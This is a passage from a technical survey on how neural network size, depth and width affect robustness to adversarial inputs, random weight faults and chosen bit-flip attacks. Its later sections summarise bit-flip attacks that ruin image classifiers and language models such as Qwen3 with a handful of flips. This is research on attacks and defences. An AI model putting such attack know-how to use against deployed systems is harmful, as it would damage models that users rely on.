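| 0.25 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

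Each increase in size helped, but the gains shrank sharply. Increasing the parameter count from 4 million to 68 million added 3.8 points of clean accuracy and only 1.3 points of robust accuracy. The network with 4 million parameters was already more robust than the standard network with 46 million.

The advantage of the new shape shrinks under a stronger attack. The largest network in the table beat a standard WideResNet of nearly equal size by 2.3 points under the 20-step attack and by 0.85 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.8 points with standard adversarial training and 0.4 with TRADES. The smallest of these differences are no larger than the variation Wu and colleagues saw between repeated runs of similar networks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a narrower last stage and the same total parameter count gained 0.7 points.

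Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage is special because it most directly influences how strongly the output responds to the input. They measured the largest change that an attack produced in the network's scores, relative to the size of the perturbation. Narrowing the last stage lowered this sensitivity for the whole network. Narrowing the first stage made that stage's own outputs less sensitive, but not the final scores.

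The finding may be specific to adversarial training or to these networks. Tang and colleagues found that adding layers to the last stage improved the robustness of normally trained networks on ImageNet. The two studies differ in training, dataset and architecture, so it is unclear which difference reverses the effect.

### Depth or width at a given size

A designer with a fixed number of parameters has to divide them between depth and width. Huang and colleagues' results slightly favour saving parameters by narrowing the last stage rather than by reducing depth, since the narrow version had 5 million fewer parameters than the shallow one and was about as robust.

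*Robust Principles*, a 2023 study of network design, recommends a range for the ratio of width to depth. Its redesigned WideResNet-70-16 has a robust accuracy of 71.07% on RobustBench, compared with 70.69% for a standard WideResNet-70-16, with both trained using 50 million generated images. The redesign also changed the first layers and the residual blocks, so the 0.4-point gain cannot be attributed to the ratio alone.

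Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNet-82-8, which is deeper and much narrower than the ordinary WideResNet-70-16. It reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters, beating the WideResNet-70-16, which has more than three times as many. Their study examines the trade-off between network size and training data, and the smaller network trained on more images for the same total computation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape either.

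### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 to work out how robustness depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. Their eight WideResNets had 28 to 82 layers and 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million generated images, from generators of varying quality. For images of a given quality, one of their main formulas for the loss is

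$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second as the data grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Better images lower $B$ and $E$.

The computation for a training run is close to $7822\,ND$, so a fixed budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$. A network that is too large leaves too little computation for data, and one that is too small cannot make full use of the data. With high-quality images, the formula puts the best size at

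$$N^* \propto \text{computation}^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{computation}^{0.52}$$

With 100 times as much computation, a developer should use a network about 9 times as large and 11 times as many images. For the lowest-quality images, a different fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for the number of images, which would mean a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images. The best network size therefore depends on the data as well as the amount of computation.

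By all the fits, the previous record holder, the WideResNet-70-16 with 70.69%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The WideResNet-82-8, trained to test this prediction, used the same amount of computation and gained 0.9 points. Making a network somewhat smaller than ideal does little harm, since the formula predicts that at half the best size it needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

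A bigger network trained with a larger budget, WideResNet-94-16, did better still. It has about 366 million parameters and reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples. The earlier network's size had been a problem only because its training budget was too small.

The formula can't represent a size at which networks become less robust, because its first term always falls as $N$ rises. It also doesn't distinguish parameters added through depth from those added through width. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same regularization strength, 5, for every network. If Wu and colleagues' result carries over to training with millions of generated images, this choice made the widest networks less robust than they could have been, and the fit underestimates the benefit of width.

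### The predicted plateau near 90%

The scaling law levels off, unlike the straight line fitted to 36 normally trained networks. It predicts a robust accuracy of only about 90% on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching that accuracy with 2024 methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's best chips.

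Some of the remaining error may come from the test itself. A perturbation of 8/255 is small, but CIFAR-10 images have only 32 by 32 pixels, and an attack on a robust network sometimes changes what the picture appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Their average accuracy was about 64%, some 25 points lower than on the original versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

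The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The two figures are both near 90%, which is suggestive, but both are uncertain. The three people were members of the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision. The plateau is extrapolated far beyond the largest training run, using only WideResNets. It also applies to only one perturbation limit, and a smaller limit would produce fewer invalid images.

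### The most robust networks and their sizes

According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench as of July 2026 dated from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network leads the benchmark's CIFAR-10 ranking. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step to that network after training to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The paper reports that this raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but that an attack designed to get around the step lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

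A vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard scores higher on AutoAttack than Bartoldson and colleagues' network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of transformer that divide each picture into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The table gives the leading results, with approximate parameter counts for the standard designs.

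| Network | Task and limit | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 304 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet, 4/255 | 197 million | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Swin-L is another kind of transformer. Its figure may be too high because it includes the same added step that a tailored attack partly defeated on CIFAR-10.

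The leading networks are all large, but the WideResNet-106-16 from 2021 has more parameters than any of them, and its robust accuracy is about 9 points lower than that of the best WideResNet. The best WideResNet is more robust because of better training and far more generated images.

Wu, Song and colleagues also measured the separate effects of network size and longer training. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, has about 86 million parameters and reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data. The larger one, with 3.5 times as many parameters, reached 72.17% after the same number of passes. Training the smaller one for three times as long gave 72.52%. By their reported speeds, this took slightly less computing time than training the larger network for 2,000 passes, so longer training was the better use of computing time. The record of 74.97% came from training the larger network for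 five times as many passes.

### A study in which larger networks did worse

Shen (2024), in *The investigation of robustness differences for variously-sized models in adversarial attacks and defense*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing VGG-16, ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and vision transformers under four attacks. After plain adversarial training, the larger models were notably less robust than the smaller ones, and Shen recommends smaller models for practical use.

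The result is weak evidence about the effect of size, because whenever the size changed, the architecture changed too. VGG-16 has about 12 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but it also lacks shortcut connections. Shen suggests that the larger models extract features differently and train less efficiently, and neither explanation is about size itself.

Vision transformers are especially sensitive to how they are trained. When Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-B/2, its clean accuracy was 75.06% with the optimizer that suits WideResNets and 94.35% with a more suitable one. In a separate test with a 40-step attack, its robust accuracy was 56.85% when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were generated. Training all four architectures with the same plain method could therefore make a transformer look fragile at any size.

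*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a training method better suited to a transformer called XCiT. It randomly alters the training images less, penalises large weights more and gradually raises the perturbation limit. This raised robust accuracy by 13 points without lowering clean accuracy. Larger versions of XCiT were slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracies on RobustBench of 56.14%, 57.27% and 57.58% for the small, medium and large versions. Shen's result suggests that a large network may gain little from a basic defence, but it does not show that the same architecture becomes less robust as it grows.

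## Changes to the weights: random noise, chosen bit flips and the role of depth

Changes to a network's stored weights can be random, as with faulty memory or an imprecise chip, or chosen by an attacker. Some networks withstand thousands of random changes but fail after two chosen ones, so the effect of network size has to be examined separately for each kind of change.

### Why some weights matter more than others

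Let $R(\theta)$ be a network's average loss with weights $\theta$, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes to them. If the changes are small, the loss rises by about

$$R(\theta + \Delta) - R(\theta) \approx g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

The gradient $g$ holds the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian $H$ holds the curvatures, or how quickly those slopes change. Training ends near a low point of the loss, where the slopes are close to zero, so the curvature term dominates. Galil and colleagues use this expansion to explain why a few weights can be critical. Changing one weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0001 if the curvature along that weight is 0.02, and by 1 if it is 200.

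The same expansion explains why chosen changes do more harm than random ones. A change of Euclidean norm $r$ in a random direction raises the loss on average by $\tfrac12 r^2$ times the average curvature, while an attacker who picks the direction can raise it by $\tfrac12 r^2$ times the largest curvature.

Two hypothetical networks have 1 million and 100 million weights. In both, the loss has a curvature of 100 in 1,000 directions and is flat in all others, so the average curvature is 0.1 in the small network and 0.001 in the large one. A random weight change with a norm of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0005 in the small network and by a hundredth of that in the large one. A change of the same norm chosen to raise the loss as much as possible raises it by 0.5 in both. The large network's redundant weights therefore protect it against random changes but not against chosen ones.

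Even the large network's protection against random changes depends on how the noise budget is set. If every weight receives noise of the same size, the total norm of the noise is ten times as large in the large network, and the loss rises by the same amount in both networks.

### How an error grows or fades in later layers

A change in an early layer also alters the input to every layer after it. Tsai and colleagues bound the effect on the margin, which is the score of one class minus the score of another. Suppose that every weight in layer $N$ of an $L$-layer network can change by up to $\epsilon$. For any layer before the last, the margin changes by at most

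$$\epsilon\,\|z^{N-1}\|_1 \left(\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1} s_k\right) \|w_i - w_j\|_1$$

The formula follows the error through the network:

1. The list of numbers entering layer $N$ is $z^{N-1}$, and $\|z^{N-1}\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. Multiplied by $\epsilon$, it gives the largest error in any neuron of layer $N$.
2. For each later layer, $s_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. The error can grow by this factor at each layer.
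3. The last layer has weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ for the two classes. The difference between them converts the error into a change in the margin.

If the network's top score leads every other by more than the corresponding bound, the label cannot change.

When all layers change at once, the bound is the sum of one such term per layer, plus a simpler term for the last. A deeper network therefore has more terms in the sum and more factors in the product. The table shows the total for $\epsilon = 0.001$, with inputs to each layer that sum to 50 and last-layer weights that differ by 4 in total.

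| Layers | $s_k = 0.5$ | $s_k = 1$ | $s_k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 3.9 | about 105,000 |

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a theoretical study of random bit flips, describes the same three possibilities. Errors can fade from layer to layer, add up roughly in proportion to depth, or grow.

Like the product of Lipschitz constants, this bound can far exceed the true effect, because it ignores that positive and negative weights partly cancel in practice. Under He initialization, the absolute weights of a neuron with 512 inputs sum to about 25, so each such layer multiplies the bound by at least 25. Tsai and colleagues tested their theory mainly on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and did not compare networks of different depth. Training with a penalty based on the bound roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation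 size.

Experiments within single networks support the idea that errors in early layers can do more damage. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, made 20 chosen bit flips in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 10.06%, about chance level, when all the flips were in the first convolutional layer, but was still 84.61% when they were all in the last layer. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that lower layers of convolutional networks are more fragile than higher ones.

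Both results compare positions within a network, and shallow networks also have a first layer, so neither result implies that deeper networks are more fragile overall. The pattern may also depend on the network's design, since Rakin and colleagues found that the most damaging flips were spread fairly evenly over the layers of ResNets.

### Random bit flips

Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly selected weights in 48 ImageNet classifiers. For many of them, even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but 16 lost at least half their accuracy. The share of weights flipped ranged from about 2.9% in MobileNet V2 to 0.07% in VGG-19.

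The storage format also affects robustness to bit flips. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. In the 32-bit version, flipping the highest exponent bit of one random weight could ruin the network. An 8-bit format limits how large any weight can become. We would therefore learn little about the effect of size by comparing a large 8-bit network with a small 32-bit one.

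Average results can hide rare failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters and 8-bit weights, in which each eligible bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 trials (5.2%) its perplexity exceeded 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well. Redundancy made failure unlikely in any one trial, but the study also found single bits that could cause a collapse if flipped.

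*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports that training can change how a transformer's size affects its reliability on faulty hardware. In simulations where the hardware randomly dropped blocks of weights from the calculations, ordinary transformers did not become more reliable with size. Transformers trained to tolerate these faults came closer to the performance of fault-free models as they grew, although they needed more compute to train at higher fault rates.

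### Noise in analog chips

Some chips store each weight as a physical quantity, such as the electrical conductance of a tiny device, and use that device to multiply by the weight. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) describes two main errors in this hardware. Write noise arises because a chip cannot set a conductance exactly, and read noise arises because the conductance then fluctuates. The paper models both together as Gaussian noise on every weight. Unlike a bit flip, which can change one weight greatly, this noise changes every weight slightly.

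*Accuracy and Resiliency of Analog Compute-in-Memory Inference Engines* (2020) compares Wide ResNets with 16 and 28 layers on CIFAR-100 under simulated device noise. The deeper network lost less accuracy as the noise increased, but both failed completely at 14% noise. This is evidence against the idea that errors must grow with depth, though the deeper network's extra weights may have helped it.

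The 16-layer network tolerated more noise on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-100. Dropout and a penalty on large weights could make the 28-layer network more tolerant, so an experimenter who regularized the larger network more heavily could mistake the added tolerance for an effect of size.

*CorrectNet* (2022) reports a more direct way to stop errors from growing between layers. The method limits each layer's Lipschitz constant during training and adds a step that compensates for the remaining errors. In one case, noise had reduced a network's accuracy to 1.69%, and the method restored accuracy to more than 95% of its original value. Whether a deep network amplifies noise therefore depends partly on how it is trained.

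Quantization also changes the weights, by rounding them. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that retraining can compensate for severe quantization in complex networks, while smaller networks lose more accuracy. But retraining lets the other weights adjust to the change, which they cannot do when a fault occurs during use.

### Chosen flips in 48 image classifiers

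Galil and colleagues also tested sign flips that an attacker chooses. Two flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%, from 80.4% to about 0.2%. With ten flips, most of the 48 networks lost over 60% of their accuracy. The paper reports 43 such networks, but its detailed results show 42 for each of the attack's two versions.

Across five families of networks, size showed no clear correlation with damage. The results for the ResNets after ten flips illustrate why it is difficult to find a trend:

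| Network | Parameters | Relative loss, version A | Relative loss, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 51.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 32.4% | 32.4% |

ResNet-152, the deepest and largest, lost the least. In the RegNetY family, by contrast, the smallest network lost 64.1% and the largest 99.5%. Among the EfficientNets, the largest network, B7, lost no more than 27%, while the next largest, B6, lost about 97%.

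ResNet-50 is hard to compare with the others because it was probably trained differently. It started with higher clean accuracy than ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which used the older of PyTorch's two sets of weights.

The two versions of the attack also gave very different results for some networks. ResNet-50 appears moderately robust under version A and extremely fragile under version B. EfficientNetV2-S shows the reverse, with a loss of 90.7% under version A and 12.8% under version B. A network that survives one search for damaging bits may fail under another, so ResNet-152's loss of 32.4% is only a lower limit on the damage that ten flips can do.

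The VGG networks were not among the five families in the size comparison, but they are better for isolating depth, because their parameter counts differ little. With batch normalization, and with the same results from both versions of the attack, their relative losses were:

| Network | One flip | Five flips | Ten flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 56.3% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| VGG-13 | 22.2% | 83.8% | 96.8% |
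| VGG-16 | 13.0% | 69.5% | 88.9% |
| VGG-19 | 14.1% | 72.2% | 97.4% |

The deeper networks lost less accuracy from the first few flips, but by ten flips most of the difference had disappeared. This is the opposite of what one would expect from errors growing as they pass through later layers. But each depth has only one trained network, so chance differences in training could explain part of the pattern.

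### Why redundancy does not stop an attacker

Suppose ten weights in a network are critical, meaning that flipping any one of them ruins it. If 1,000 random flips occur among 1 million weights, the chance that at least one hits a critical weight is about 1%. If the network has 100 million weights and still only ten critical ones, the same number of flips has about a 0.01% chance. An attacker who knows the locations of the critical weights needs one flip in either network.

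The larger network is safer from random flips here only because the number of flips stayed the same. If 0.1% of the weights flip in each network, the larger one receives 100,000 flips and its risk is also about 1%.

The advantage also disappears if the number of critical weights grows in proportion to the network's size. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* cites evidence that language models depend on a few unusually large "super weights", and that the number of these weights increases with longer training.

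A defender can use the same imbalance by protecting only the critical weights, for example with extra copies or error-correcting codes. Galil and colleagues tested this against up to ten flips by the attack of Rakin and colleagues:

| Network | Loss without protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
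| MobileNet V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Protecting 1% of the weights made three of the networks almost immune, but MobileNet V2, the smallest, still lost 44.3% of its accuracy. The choice of which weights to protect is essential, since protecting a random 20% of the sign bits hardly helped in a separate test with 100,000 random flips.

### Flip counts from 2019 and 2020

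Earlier experiments counted the bit flips needed to reduce a network to random guessing. On ImageNet, with 8-bit weights, Rakin and colleagues needed a median of 17 flips for AlexNet, 13 for ResNet-18, and 11 each for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They observed that ResNets with more parameters needed fewer flips. With five trials per network, a difference of two flips is weak evidence for that trend.

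Their results on CIFAR-10 suggest the opposite. The four ResNets tested share one design but differ in the number of layers. The table gives the median of five trials for weights stored with 8, 6 and 4 bits, and lists parameter counts for the standard designs.

| Network | Parameters | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 12 | 12 | 14 |
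| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 18 | 17 | 21 |

ResNet-56 needed more flips than ResNet-20 in every format, but it also has about three times as many weights. Measured by the fraction of weights changed, the deeper network was about twice as fragile with 8-bit and 6-bit weights and about equally fragile with 4-bit weights.

For comparison, Galil and colleagues list a 2020 attack that needed 23 flips for ResNet-50 and two for MobileNet V2. MobileNet V2 has slightly more layers than ResNet-50 but about a seventh of the parameters, so depth does not explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the same attack needed three flips for VGG-11 and 13 for VGG-16. These two have similar parameter counts, and the deeper one withstood more flips, as in the newer ImageNet results.

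### Weights that keep accuracy and lose robustness

An attacker may prefer a change that users do not notice. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2022) studied small weight changes that barely reduce accuracy on ordinary images but make the network much easier to fool with perturbed ones.

The three-pixel classifier from the backdoor theory shows how this is possible. One pixel is always black in ordinary images, so putting a large weight on it doesn't change their labels, but slightly brightening that pixel can then change the label.

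For deep networks, Yu and colleagues measure robustness at an image by dividing the lead of the correct class by how quickly that lead changes with the pixels, and squaring the result. This approximates the squared distance to the nearest wrong label. Suppose that each weight can change by up to $\gamma$ in a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of equal width. Under their conditions, some change keeps the image's label correct and reduces its robustness $R$ so that

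$$\frac{R_{\text{changed}}}{R_{\text{original}}} \le \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,\gamma^2 q/(4A)}$$

This is a slightly simplified form of the theorem. $A$ is an upper limit on the squared sensitivity of each class score to the pixels. The constant $q$ depends on how strongly the hidden layers respond to the image and how strongly the scores respond to the hidden layers.

The number of layers appears because the attacker can change each layer to make the network more sensitive to nearby images while keeping that layer's output for the original image the same. Each layer adds to the squared sensitivity. If $\gamma^2 q/(4A)$ is 0.1, the remaining robustness is at most one half with 11 hidden layers and one tenth with 91. A sufficiently deep network can therefore lose almost all its robustness, however small $\gamma$ is.

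This conclusion requires $A$ and $q$ to stay about the same as layers are added, which the theorem does not guarantee. The single-image version also requires every hidden neuron to respond to the image, but many neurons in ordinary networks output zero. A second theorem, for a distribution of images, relaxes this requirement. It assumes instead that ordinary images use only some of the possible directions in each hidden layer, which lets the attacker change the weights unnoticed.

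Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for width in networks with one hidden layer. Their result requires the width to exceed a threshold that rises as the smallest difference between two classes' last-layer weights falls. With random weights, that difference shrinks about as fast as the width grows, so widening a network may never bring it above the threshold.

### More layers made this attack easier

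Yu and colleagues took VGG-19 networks and either added 8 to 32 layers at constant width or widened them at constant depth. They adversarially trained the networks on CIFAR-10, then attacked the weights, changing each by up to 2% or 4% of its size. The adversarial rate is the share of clean accuracy that the attack preserves times the share of robust accuracy that it removes, so a higher rate means a more successful attack. Each accuracy cell lists the value before the attack, then the values at 2% and 4%.

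| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Adversarial rate at 2% and 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 80, 78, 77 | 45, 38, 30 | 0.15, 0.32 |
| 8 more layers | 80, 76, 78 | 47, 37, 32 | 0.20, 0.31 |
| 16 more layers | 78, 74, 75 | 44, 35, 27 | 0.19, 0.37 |
| 24 more layers | 79, 73, 73 | 43, 30, 20 | 0.28, 0.49 |
| 32 more layers | 76, 72, 71 | 44, 28, 19 | 0.34, 0.53 |
| 1.25 times as wide | 80, 77, 76 | 42, 37, 29 | 0.12, 0.29 |
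| 1.5 times as wide | 81, 78, 77 | 41, 36, 30 | 0.12, 0.26 |
| 2 times as wide | 78, 76, 74 | 44, 39, 31 | 0.11, 0.28 |
| 2.5 times as wide | 80, 79, 76 | 44, 35, 30 | 0.20, 0.30 |

At the 4% limit, the original network lost a third of its robust accuracy, the deepest lost 57% and the widest lost 32%. Widening a network 2.5 times gives it roughly six times as many weights, so parameter count alone cannot explain why the deeper networks were more vulnerable. By a second measure, based on the approximate distance to a wrong label, the adversarial rate at 4% was 0.36 for VGG-19, 0.48 for the deepest network and 0.35 for the widest.

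This is the clearest evidence in the weight experiments that depth itself can make a network easier to disrupt, but it comes from only one design, a plain network without shortcut connections. Such networks become harder to train as they get deeper, and the deepest one started with the lowest clean accuracy. The limit on changes also applies to each weight separately, so the attacker could change more layers in the deeper networks.

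The same study includes ResNet-56, which has shortcuts. Yu and colleagues compared it with VGG-19 when every weight could change by up to 10%, either at random or as the attacker chose:

| Change | VGG-19, clean and robust accuracy | ResNet-56, clean and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 45% | 83%, 49% |
| Random | 78%, 34% | 81%, 46% |
| Chosen | 77%, 8% | 87%, 1% |

ResNet-56 was more robust than the other network to random weight changes but less robust to chosen ones. Its clean accuracy even rose under the attack, so a user who checked only ordinary images might think the network had improved. The comparison shows that tolerance to random noise is a poor guide to safety from an attacker, but it does not isolate the effect of depth, size or design, because the two networks differ in all three.

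### The number or the fraction of changed weights

Some of the largest differences by size come from language models. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) flipped between 50 and 10,000 bits in models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. After 5,000 flips, the smallest model's accuracy was 0.048, while the largest model's was 0.584. They attribute the difference to redundancy in the larger models.

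However, the same number of flips is a much smaller fraction of a larger model's weights. Their results for a model with 7 billion parameters can be used to compare both measures. The fractions below assume that each flip changes a different weight.

| Parameters | Flips | Changed weights per billion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5,000 | 3,333 | 0.048 |
| 7 billion | 5,000 | 714 | 0.153 |
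| 7 billion | 500 | 71 | 0.407 |
| 70 billion | 5,000 | 71 | 0.584 |

After 5,000 bit flips in each model, the 70-billion-parameter model was 43 points more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one. The gap was 18 points when the same fraction of each model's weights was changed. More than half of the 43-point gap therefore seems to arise because 5,000 flips change a smaller fraction of the larger model's weights. The larger model may also have been more accurate before any flips, which could explain some or all of the remaining 18 points.

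Random faults become more numerous as a model grows, so much of the larger model's apparent advantage against them disappears. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs far fewer flips. Galil and colleagues needed two to reduce the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, from 78% to 0% on 50 mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, lost 95% of its accuracy after four flips, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia lost all of its accuracy after 17.
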